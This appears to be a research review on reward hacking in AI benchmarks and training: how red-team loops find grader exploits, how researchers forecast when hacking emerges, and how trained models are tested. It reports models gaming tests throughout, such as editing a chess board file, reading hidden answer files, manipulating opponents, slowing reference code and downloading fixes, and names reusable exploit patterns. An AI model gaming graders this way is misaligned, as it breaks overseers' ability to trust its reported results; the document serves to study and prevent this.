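In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models were not shown the grader. They passed in 4,848 attempts, and a language-model judge classified 75 per cent of these as hacks. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. Many of these tasks had several independent exploits, so blocking one left the others open.

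Their remedy is a loop with three models. A "hacker" gets up to three attempts to cheat. If it succeeds, a "fixer" changes the grader to block the exploit, and a "solver" then attempts the task honestly. The change stands only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails or after ten rounds.

Two additions help the hacker and fixer cover more exploits. The first lets the hacker read the grader's code. On one task from KernelBench, which scores a program by its speed relative to a reference program, hackers with this access discovered they could slow the reference down. In 49 attempts without the code, no hacker found this exploit. The second shares repairs among tasks that use the same grading software.

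With both additions, a loop run on Gemini 3 Flash cut the attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76 per cent to zero on KernelBench, where one grader serves every task. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own tests, the rate fell from 39 to 17 per cent. When the attacker was given descriptions of published exploits, its success rate on Terminal-Bench fell only from 50 to 39 per cent.

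Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, begin by moving the grader into a separate sandbox, an isolated environment that receives only the agent's expected output files. The loop then looks for the remaining flaws. They ran it with GPT-5.6-Luna and tested the result with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in these percentages of attempts:

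| Type of attempt | Original tasks | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, knowing only the task | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attack, with published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attack, with the grader's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest attempt | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Separation blocked most published exploits but barely hindered an attacker that could read the grader. Such an attacker still succeeded more than half the time after the loop. Much of the remaining protection therefore depends on keeping the grader secret, and it would weaken if the tests leaked or the feedback revealed them. These figures don't predict how often a model would hack in ordinary use, because the attackers were told to cheat.

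Zhong and colleagues found 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 hackable, whereas Zeng and colleagues report 47. Both papers report the same total of 3,632 hacks, and the earlier one removed duplicate tasks from overlapping benchmarks, so the difference may come from how the tasks were counted rather than from newly discovered exploits.

### Confirming that an exploit is real

An attack can pass the tests by solving the task, in which case it is not an exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checks for this on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each with a reference fix known to be correct. Rajan discards patches that match the reference fix. For each remaining task, a language model then writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counts as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the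 reference fix on at least one input.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 of 49 tasks at first looked hackable, but the attacker had passed three of them only by using the reference fix, which left 11 (22.4 per cent). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8 per cent of tasks were hackable over three runs. Both attackers saw part of the reference fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. When Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown it, the rate fell to 32.0 per cent, and 31 per cent of its passing "exploits" were the reference fix itself, perhaps because doing the task is the easiest way to pass when the fix is short.

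Running two patches can show that they behave differently, but not that one is wrong. Rajan also ran 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the task described. A language model reviewed the differences and judged only 6.9 per cent of the 873 patches wrong, since many of the differences were harmless, such as those in ordering or formatting. A second model agreed with most of the verdicts but judged more patches wrong. The rate is 6.4 per cent if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5 per cent if either is enough, and no person checked their verdicts.

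Model judges were much less reliable at predicting whether a repair would work. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits and then had a judge predict whether each test would succeed. In one run, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct work. Across four runs, the judge's prediction that a test blocked an exploit was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that execution could check. In the run without a preliminary check against the reference fix, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

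Human checks have limits too. Zhong and colleagues inspected the first 49 tasks in which their judge had reported a hack and found no false positives. Even if those tasks had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6 per cent, and it gives no information about hacks the judge missed. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 39 passing attempts as legitimate or not and agreed on 87 per cent. But the reported kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83 per cent agreement. On a finer, three-way label, the paper's model judges matched the human verdict in all 31 cases on which the two people agreed, but that comparison leaves out the cases that people found hard.

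An assessor who has a reference solution should run the code first and judge only the differences that remain. The API calls for Rajan's execution checks on SWE-bench cost $14.36.

### What an environment permits and what models do

Audits of SWE-bench Verified give very different figures depending on whether they measure what the environment permits or what particular models do in it. BenchJack's exploit passed nearly every task, and Rajan's stronger attacker found exploits in 57.8 per cent of a sample. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), instead searched records of ordinary test runs in 2025 and found that models had succeeded by looking up later versions of the code in at least 0.1 per cent of the records and by disabling checks in at least 0.2 per cent.

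A developer choosing training tasks needs to know which exploits an environment permits, because training may reinforce one that the model rarely uses at first. To interpret a published score, a reader needs to know whether the model actually used any. If evaluators observe little cheating in an environment that permits many exploits, the model may be behaving well, or it may not have found them.

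Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the model did not demonstrate the intended ability, and label it a violation only if the record shows a specific way of cheating, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote the requested tests in a new file, but the rubric required an existing one. The grader missed the error, but the agent had not cheated. A weak grader needs fixing in either case, but only violations are evidence about the model's conduct.

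On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, the share of passed tasks with a violation ranged from 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models didn't all have the same access to the internet and to the software's history, so the comparison cannot isolate their tendency to cheat. The method also leaves out failed attempts, so a task drops out of the calculation if a model stops cheating and fails it.

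CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends searching records with several AI reviewers and having people check what they flag. CAISI began with deliberately oversensitive reviewers, because people can discard a false alarm but may never see a missed case. The reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. After models in one cybersecurity benchmark crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability, CAISI added a rule to the models' instructions that such an attempt counts as a failure.

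### Repairing the cause and testing again

After one round of patches to the ten benchmarks tested with BenchJack, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, only four benchmarks had lost more than half of their hackable tasks. Those four had sounder designs, with features such as strong isolation. Three rounds of repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10 per cent in all four, and to zero in two. If the agent and grader run in the same process, a patch is easy to bypass and the benchmark needs a redesign.

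Closing one exploit can also push a model towards another. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) made 305 repairs while training a model on 147 environments. Sixty environments had revealed some form of the reference answer, most often through feedback or error messages. In one coding environment, they removed the software's later versions from its stored history. A later audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions, the model downloaded the project or the fix from the internet instead. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others.

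Luo and colleagues therefore test a repair by replaying the recorded exploit to check that the old route is closed, then running fresh attempts to see whether models reach the same information by another route. On one task, the replay failed, but one of seven fresh attempts read a copy of the hidden test that the repair had left elsewhere. The fresh attempts also show whether the task is still solvable. After the researchers cut off internet access in a robot-modelling task, one of three models solved it honestly, in one of its three attempts. The evidence comes from only three repaired tasks.

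Later software changes can reopen a closed exploit, so each one is worth keeping as a permanent test. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) does this for a simulated online shop. An early version calculated the attendance score by dividing periods attended by periods played, so a model that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks. The developers fixed this and wrote a test that runs after every software change. They also built an "exploiter", a scripted player that tries every closed exploit whenever they recalibrate the scores. Calibration fails unless the exploiter scores below every honest scripted player. The exploiter now averages 0.04, while honest players that trade average between 0.46 and 0.76.

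Scripts with no skill at all can reveal another flaw. In one Avalon-M1 environment, 93 per cent of the visible cases in one category expected a program to report an error, so a submission that always reported an error earned much of the available score. One remedy is to grade with Youden's J:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

A submission that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, however many cases are invalid, and a perfect one scores 1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a similar check before training. A command-line task must give the reference solution full marks and a script that does nothing zero, each in five runs out of five. Reflection then discards any task that an adversarial agent hacks.

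### Graders that reject correct work

A grader can also fail correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. In training, this error penalises good work and can make cheating relatively more rewarding. In StoreBench, a rounding fault made some full refunds fail while refunds of less than the customer was owed went through, so an honest player lost marks.

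Repairs can introduce the same error. When Zhong and colleagues checked KernelBench repairs only against the reference solution, the fixer blocked a legitimate compilation method that the reference didn't use. Zeng and colleagues now apply three checks: a review of the patch, a replay of known honest solutions and a fresh honest attempt. They also tried repairing each task only once, after collecting up to 15 successful attacks. Attackers who could read the grader then succeeded in 83.3 per cent of attempts with the three checks and 72.5 per cent without them. But honest attempts passed 93.8 per cent of the time with the checks and only 83.0 per cent without them, so some of the apparent gain in security from skipping the checks came from rejecting correct work.

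Reflection uses an AI judge to look for graders that reject valid solutions. The judge examines whether the instructions justify each requirement in the tests and, where practical, writes a different valid solution to see whether the grader rejects it. An audit that reports only successful attacks would miss these faults and would find nothing wrong with a grader that rejected every solution.

### When a search finds nothing

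A clean audit shows only that one searcher, with particular access and a limited number of attempts, found no exploit. Rajan ran Sonnet 5.5 three times on the same 49 tasks and found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run, but 35 across all three. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, in which they repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from that version and hacked 23.

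As with best-of-n selection, a search with few attempts will usually miss a rare exploit that a long training run may find. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments beforehand, but discovered many types of flaw only from the model's behaviour during training.

Submitting deliberately corrupted outputs to graders may also reveal flaws that attacks miss. Rajan took correct outputs from 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that gave full marks when key values were missing. Earlier attacks had hacked none of those five tasks. An audit report should therefore state which model attacked, what it could read, how many attempts it made and how the assessor confirmed the results.

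## Forecasting whether training will produce hacking

An exploit found in an audit may never matter in training. Training reinforces it only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it more than the policy's other answers. Researchers have measured these conditions to predict which known exploit a small model would take up first and roughly when. Their methods do not cover unidentified exploits.

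### How often the untrained model hacks

The simplest predictor is how often the policy hacks before training. Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training AI, tested this with a planted exploit in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. The company ran the experiment with six different words.

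| Rewarded word | Answers containing it before training (%) | Steps until half of answers contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16 | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59 | 0 |

Above a starting rate of about 1 per cent, each doubling of the rate saved three to five training steps. The word "Tuesday", which has no natural place in such a story, appeared in 47.7 per cent of answers by the time training stopped at step 100, and was still spreading. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, because rare ones only take longer to spread.

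The data don't fully support that conclusion. At 128 answers per step, a word that appears in 0.16 per cent of answers turns up about once every five steps. An exploit that appears once in a million answers would turn up about once every 7,800 steps, so a run of a few hundred steps would probably miss it. The three lowest rates also match one, two and three occurrences in 640 answers. If that was the sample size, their order could easily be due to chance.

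The difficulty of the honest task also affects how quickly a model learns to hack. In other experiments the hidden word was "silver", and the model also earned reward for following explicit rules, such as writing exactly five sentences. "Silver" appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the model had to follow every rule to earn anything, which it almost never managed. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model followed from the start, and 77 steps when the model earned credit for each of seven rules. In the first two cases the model could hardly raise its score honestly, so the hidden reward had more influence. A rule against the letter v encouraged "silver", even though the word breaks that rule, because it made the honest score harder to raise. A developer who adds a test to block an exploit should therefore check that the model can still make progress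 on the task.

These results are compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that the starting hack rate is a poor guide to onset. Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different models and training settings. The starting rate can help an assessor rank exploits within one planned run, but it isn't enough to compare one run with another.

### Counting rewarded exploits

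A frequent exploit gains nothing if the grader rejects it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine the two rates in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the exploit × share of those that the grader accepts

If the policy writes 256 answers per step, 2 per cent of them contain an exploit, and the grader accepts 60 per cent of those, then training rewards about three answers with the exploit per step.

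Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with a language model judging its answers. Some judges mark a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers matched any of 14 known exploit patterns of this kind, and without intervention no pattern took hold within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples.

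In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the model began to exploit the judge. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in six of these runs, and the model's starting rate alone in two. The 12 runs began from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not independent tests. For six further runs, with only two patterns added, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training and correctly predicted both the first pattern and the period of its onset every time. Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting whether a pattern will take hold at all, with an AUC of 0.974 against 0.937 for the acceptance rate alone.

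Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before hacking began. In the main runs, it began after training had rewarded between 234 and 804 copies of the pattern. A judge's overall accuracy predicted hacking poorly. Of two related judges, the more accurate one accepted a lone bracket on 63 per cent of problems, and the less accurate one on 13 per cent. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one.

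The researchers also blocked one pattern at a time, as a developer might after an audit. Blocking the first pattern to take hold delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, because a different pattern replaced it. Predictions recorded beforehand were correct about which pattern would take hold in three of four such runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30 per cent of problems and the model's ordinary answers on 26 per cent, so the pattern brought little extra reward.

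The reason lies in the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the grader accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer carries this weight in the update:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The weight is 1.9 when q is 0.2 and 0.7 when q is 0.64. A successful exploit therefore has much more influence on a hard problem, where few other answers earn any reward, than on an easy one. Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation only on hard problems, though their hard and easy problems also came from different sources.

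Exposure predicts only which exploit emerges first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Once one exploit makes up most of each group, only an exploit that succeeds more often can score above the group's average. An assessor should therefore keep lower-ranked exploits on the list, especially those that the grader nearly always accepts.

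Real fine-tuning data can also introduce exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can solve an arithmetic puzzle or cheat by tampering with the tests. When about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating, some models hacked almost every time during reinforcement learning, which the paper contrasts with models that had seen no such examples. The contrast is less clear in *Checking the Checkers*, where two of six models hacked with the cheating examples and two of eight hacked without them. Searching the fine-tuning data for examples of cheating is still an easy precaution.

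### Flaws that training leaves alone

Some rewarded exploits become rarer during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. They calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", which is how far above or below average a correct grader scores the answers containing it. Rare phrases that tended to occur in good answers spread as the model improved, while those that tended to occur in bad answers faded because the model learned to avoid such answers.

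Common phrases had more serious effects. When the grader rewarded "Certainly", the models wrote mostly sound arithmetic after it and stopped improving too early. When it rewarded "python", they wrote code with an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. These results qualify Prime Intellect's claim about rare exploits. The forest story task had no other rules, so little in it discouraged the hidden word.

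A flaw can also persist without growing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied simple Python tasks with about three tests each, which let some wrong programs through. Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers per task from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran those that passed the original tests against about 100 extra ones. The share that failed the extra tests predicted where training would reward faulty answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks this check had marked as leaky, 45.9 per cent of rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others.

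Yet the overall share of such answers rose only from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of the 400 training steps to 15.2 per cent in the last. Two other small models showed no growth either. Programs that passed earned the same reward whether they were right or wrong, which gave the wrong ones little advantage. The wrong programs also had little in common, and all 55 in the largest group that Zhang examined were different. A lone bracket, by contrast, is a single exploit that works on many problems. An assessor who finds a flaw should therefore ask whether the model could reuse the exploit on other problems. About half of the answers that failed the extra tests were definitely wrong, and faults in those tests explain many of the rest.

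### Simulating a training run

Exposure describes the start of training, but the course of a run also depends on the order of the problems, the number of answers to each and the learning rate. Deng and colleagues call the starting model and these settings together a recipe. Their program, SimHack, forecasts the onset for a recipe in five steps:

1. Collect answers from the untrained model to every training problem and label each as correct, a hack or other. The shares become the starting probabilities for that problem.
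2. Select the problems that the recipe would use at this step, and draw simulated outcomes at random from the current probabilities.
3. Score the outcomes and compare each with the average for its problem, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities of correct answers and hacks on every problem, including problems that this step did not use.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to the end of the run, then simulate the whole run again, 100 times in the main test. The simulated onsets form the forecast.

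The size of the updates in step 4 comes from records of real runs. SimHack finds the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable, including how strongly a hack on one problem encourages hacks on others. In simplified form, the update is

new Δ = Δ + η(A·Δ + b)

where Δ is the change since the start of training in the log-odds of a behaviour (against an answer labelled "other"), η follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b adds new ones. SimHack recalculates A and b at each step from the simulated outcomes.

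Because the model works in log-odds, steady updates can produce what looks like a sudden takeover by hacks. Suppose an AI system's answers to one problem are initially 10 per cent correct, 1 per cent hacks and 89 per cent other. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a hack raises the hack rate to 7 per cent, and adding another 2 raises it to 36 per cent.

Deng and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using 33 recipes. The runs covered two loopholes in programming tasks. In one, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution, and the model could write its own version that passed any solution. In the other, the model could see the example tests and write code that returned only their answers.

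In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of the smaller model with one recipe, then used to forecast the onset of hacking for eight recipes on the larger model. Its forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. For comparison, using five real runs of each recipe to predict another five gave an average error of 23.5 per cent and a rank correlation of 0.67.

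A simulator can beat real runs of the same recipe because onsets vary so much between repeated runs that the median of five is unreliable. For one of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because hacking did not take over before training ended. Deng and colleagues give all such runs the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is still lower, at 12.9 per cent against 26.9 per cent for the real runs. Its advantage was much smaller for predicting an early onset, meaning the step before which hacking takes over in only a fifth of runs. There its loss was 7.9 per cent, against 8.3 per cent for the real runs. The main test covered only the first loophole.

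The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three average runs of the larger model. Generating the initial sample took additional compute, which Deng and colleagues do not report. The sample contains about a million answers (1,024 to each of 992 problems), roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates at the default settings. Recipes that start from the same model can share one sample, so SimHack is most useful to a developer who wants to compare many recipes.

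Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked four with promising forecasts and ran them. Hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. The standard orders included one that put problems prone to hacking first and one that put easy problems first, which led to an early onset. The researchers do not report running any of the designs they rejected, so the gain may come as much from how they designed the orders as from the simulator. Delaying hacking also helps only if the developer stops training in time.

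SimHack can also identify problems from which hacking spreads. It ranked first a problem for which the model had written code that hardcoded the expected answers to three inputs and returned zero for everything else. Such code was initially rarer than ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the example tests, but it eventually became the dominant behaviour.

### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

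All these forecasts need a starting hack rate, and some exploits are too rare to measure directly. If an assessor finds no hacks in 1,000 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, training with 256 answers per step would produce about three hacks every four steps.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure such rates by importance sampling, a technique that makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The researchers supply the opening words of a line of reasoning that may lead to an exploit, and the model completes the answer. For one problem, the estimate from m attempts is

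exploit rate ≈ (1/m) · Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the opening used in attempt i, and Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt produces a successful exploit and 0 if not. The model would write this opening itself with probability p(yᵢ), and the source of the openings would write it with probability q(yᵢ).

Suppose a model starts reasoning about cheating in one of every 100,000 answers, and then cheats half the time. Its exploit rate is 5 in a million, so an assessor would need about 200,000 ordinary answers to expect a single case. Now suppose a second model writes openings that reason about cheating half the time, and the first model finishes the answers. Of 100 openings, about 50 reason about cheating, and about 25 of those lead to exploits. Each exploit is weighted by the first model's probability of writing such an opening divided by the second's, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated exploit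 rate is 25 × 0.00002/100, or 5 in a million, which matches the true rate.

If the model also exploits the tests by accident in one of every 1,000 answers with ordinary reasoning, the true rate is about 1,000 in a million. But the 50 ordinary openings will probably produce no exploit, leaving the estimate at 5 in a million, about 200 times too low. About one time in 20, an accidental exploit will turn up, and the estimate will be about 20 times too high. The method is right on average, but a single estimate is usually too low.

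EleutherAI's main contribution is a method for generating openings, which it calls reasoning interpolation. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning included. When they then let the copy reason, it often reasons towards an exploit in the original model's style. Openings of 100 words from the copy led the original model to exploits in 18.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.8 per cent for openings from an unrelated model trained the same way and 0.9 per cent for openings written by Claude.

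They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b as it learned exploits, and checked the estimates by collecting ordinary answers:

| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploits per million answers | Measured exploits per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and the last estimate in the table is impossible because it exceeds one exploit per answer. A developer could not use these estimates to certify a run as safe.

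The trend in the estimates was more informative. The researchers used its slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the model would later use a given type of exploit in more than 10 per cent of answers. By about the fourteenth step, these predictions had an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.82 using openings from the unrelated model and 0.52 using Claude's.

EleutherAI gives several reasons to discount the perfect score. The test had 16 cases, six in which an exploit emerged and ten in which it did not. Eight of the ten came from a model trained on ordinary code and mathematics, so the method mostly had to tell a model trained on exploits from one that was not. Of the 60 pairs behind the AUC, only 12 compare types of exploit within the same model. The model also learned by imitating examples of exploits. EleutherAI had tried reinforcement learning earlier, but its *Investigating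 reward hacking* reports that the Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

The method also assumes that a model reasons about an exploit before using it, which was often not the case. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5 per cent of successful exploits. By checkpoint 44, that figure had fallen to 16.7 per cent. Hacks looked accidental at first and deliberate only later, so openings about cheating did not reflect how most early hacks came about.

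### Questioning the model during training

A developer can also look for warning signs once training has begun. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measure a set of abilities they call PRIME. At intervals during training, they show the model a fixed set of programming tasks with finished solutions. They ask whether each solution solves the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass without solving the task, if that is possible. Two other language models grade each reply from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three replies get at least 4.

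In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter coding model was trained against tests with three known loopholes. Its replies improved in a regular order. Its judgements of correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, its predictions of what the tests would accept at step 47, and its explanations of exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25 per cent in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164, about 40 steps after the combined score reached 0.35.

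The score also adds information to the current hack rate. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and recorded the average hack rate 20 steps later, in per cent:

| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5 | 18 | 37 |
| 5–15% | 12 | 31 | 56 |
| 15–30% | 25 | 48 | 63 |

On average, a model that rarely hacked but had a high score was therefore closer to widespread hacking than one that already hacked in 15 to 30 per cent of answers but had a low score. But Beigi and colleagues do not report how often a forecast for a single run would be wrong. They also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40-step lead does not show how much warning a threshold fixed in advance would give.

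The score measures whether a model can recognise and explain an exploit, not whether it will use it. When the researchers switched a hacking model to a correct reward, its hack rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but its score stayed at about 0.73. A monitor based on the score alone would have kept flagging the model. This would have been partly justified, because sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps when the faulty reward returned. The score is also a poor basis for comparing models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in a comparison of model families, 0.82, but a lower hack rate than the other instruction-tuned models.

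Beigi and colleagues found related signals in the model's internal activity a few steps earlier still. Removing these signals cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points. But they located the signals using data from step 200, after hacking had set in, so a developer would need to complete one run before using the signals as a warning in the next.

### What the forecasts depend on

Prime Intellect, Deng and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Beigi and colleagues all knew the loopholes beforehand. Prime Intellect planted a word in prose tasks, and the other three studied programming tasks with exploits they had built in or already described. In ordinary training, developers often learn of an exploit only when the model uses it, as Zarov and colleagues did. Exposure, importance sampling and the PRIME score require an exploit that somebody can describe.

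All four also had a reliable way to detect hacks, either by searching for the word or by running a stronger set of tests. A weaker detector distorts the forecast as well as the count. If it catches only half of all hacks, the recorded hack rate can't reach 50 per cent until every answer is a hack, so an onset defined at that level will appear far too late or not at all.

The models were small by current standards, mostly between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters, and size affects what a model can exploit. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a hack rate of 8 per cent at the end of training, compared with 65 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model. SimHack's forecasts carried over from a smaller model to a larger one when both could use the same loophole. If only the larger model can find an exploit, training the smaller one provides no data on how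 that exploit spreads.

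## Testing the trained model for gaming

After training, an assessor can give the model a set of tasks and count how often it cheats. The count depends heavily on how the tasks are designed and on whether the model treats them as a test. Four current models each hacked at least 78 per cent of the tasks in one published test and at most 2 per cent in another.

### Tasks with no honest solution

If a model can't reach a goal honestly, every success must be a hack. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an early test of this kind, in which Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

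ImpossibleBench applies the idea to programming. Its tests contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by treating the tests as special cases. The pass rate therefore measures how often the model hacks, and nobody has to judge individual runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 hacked between 78 and 100 per cent of these tasks.

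With rates that high, the test can hardly rank current models. It also doesn't show what they do when honest work would succeed. The label is open to dispute too, because a programmer given tests that contradict a specification may reasonably assume that the tests take precedence unless told otherwise.

Tasks can become impossible by accident. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a configuration error prevented a model from completing its task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code that contacted an internet service outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. The incident did no damage, but it is a reason to include some impossible tasks in testing and check whether the model reports the problem or looks for a way round it.

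### Planted shortcuts

To learn what a model does when it has a choice, a tester can leave a shortcut in a solvable task and log every use of it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Their software handles every action the model takes and gives it a small simulated file system. Depending on the game, this contains one or more of four shortcuts:

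- a hidden file with the answer
- the game's source code, with a bug that the model can exploit
- a file with the opponent's instructions
- a file whose contents the software passes to the opponent on every turn, so that the model can manipulate it

The software records a hack when the model opens the hidden answer or the opponent's instructions, exploits the bug, or writes to the opponent's input. The main comparison covered 12 models and 21 games. Each run was three games in a row, and the table gives the percentage of runs with at least one hack for six of the models.

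| Model | Hidden answer | Bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Manipulating opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 |

Testing for only one shortcut would have given a misleading ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug less often than any other model in the table but manipulated its opponent far more often. The samples are also small, with about 25 runs per model with the bug. GPT-5.4's 28 per cent is 7 of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 49 per cent. Longer runs also give a model more chances to hack. A model with an independent 10 per cent chance of hacking each game would hack at least once in 27 per cent of three-game runs.

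In separate experiments, Roth and colleagues made the games harder, such as by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and hack rates rose for most models and games. Forbidding hacks lowered the rates but not to zero. Threatening the model with replacement if it lost had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less. Over ten consecutive games of Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but much of the repetition could be explained by the model already knowing where the answer file is. Either way, a test that ends after one game will miss models that need several games to find a shortcut.

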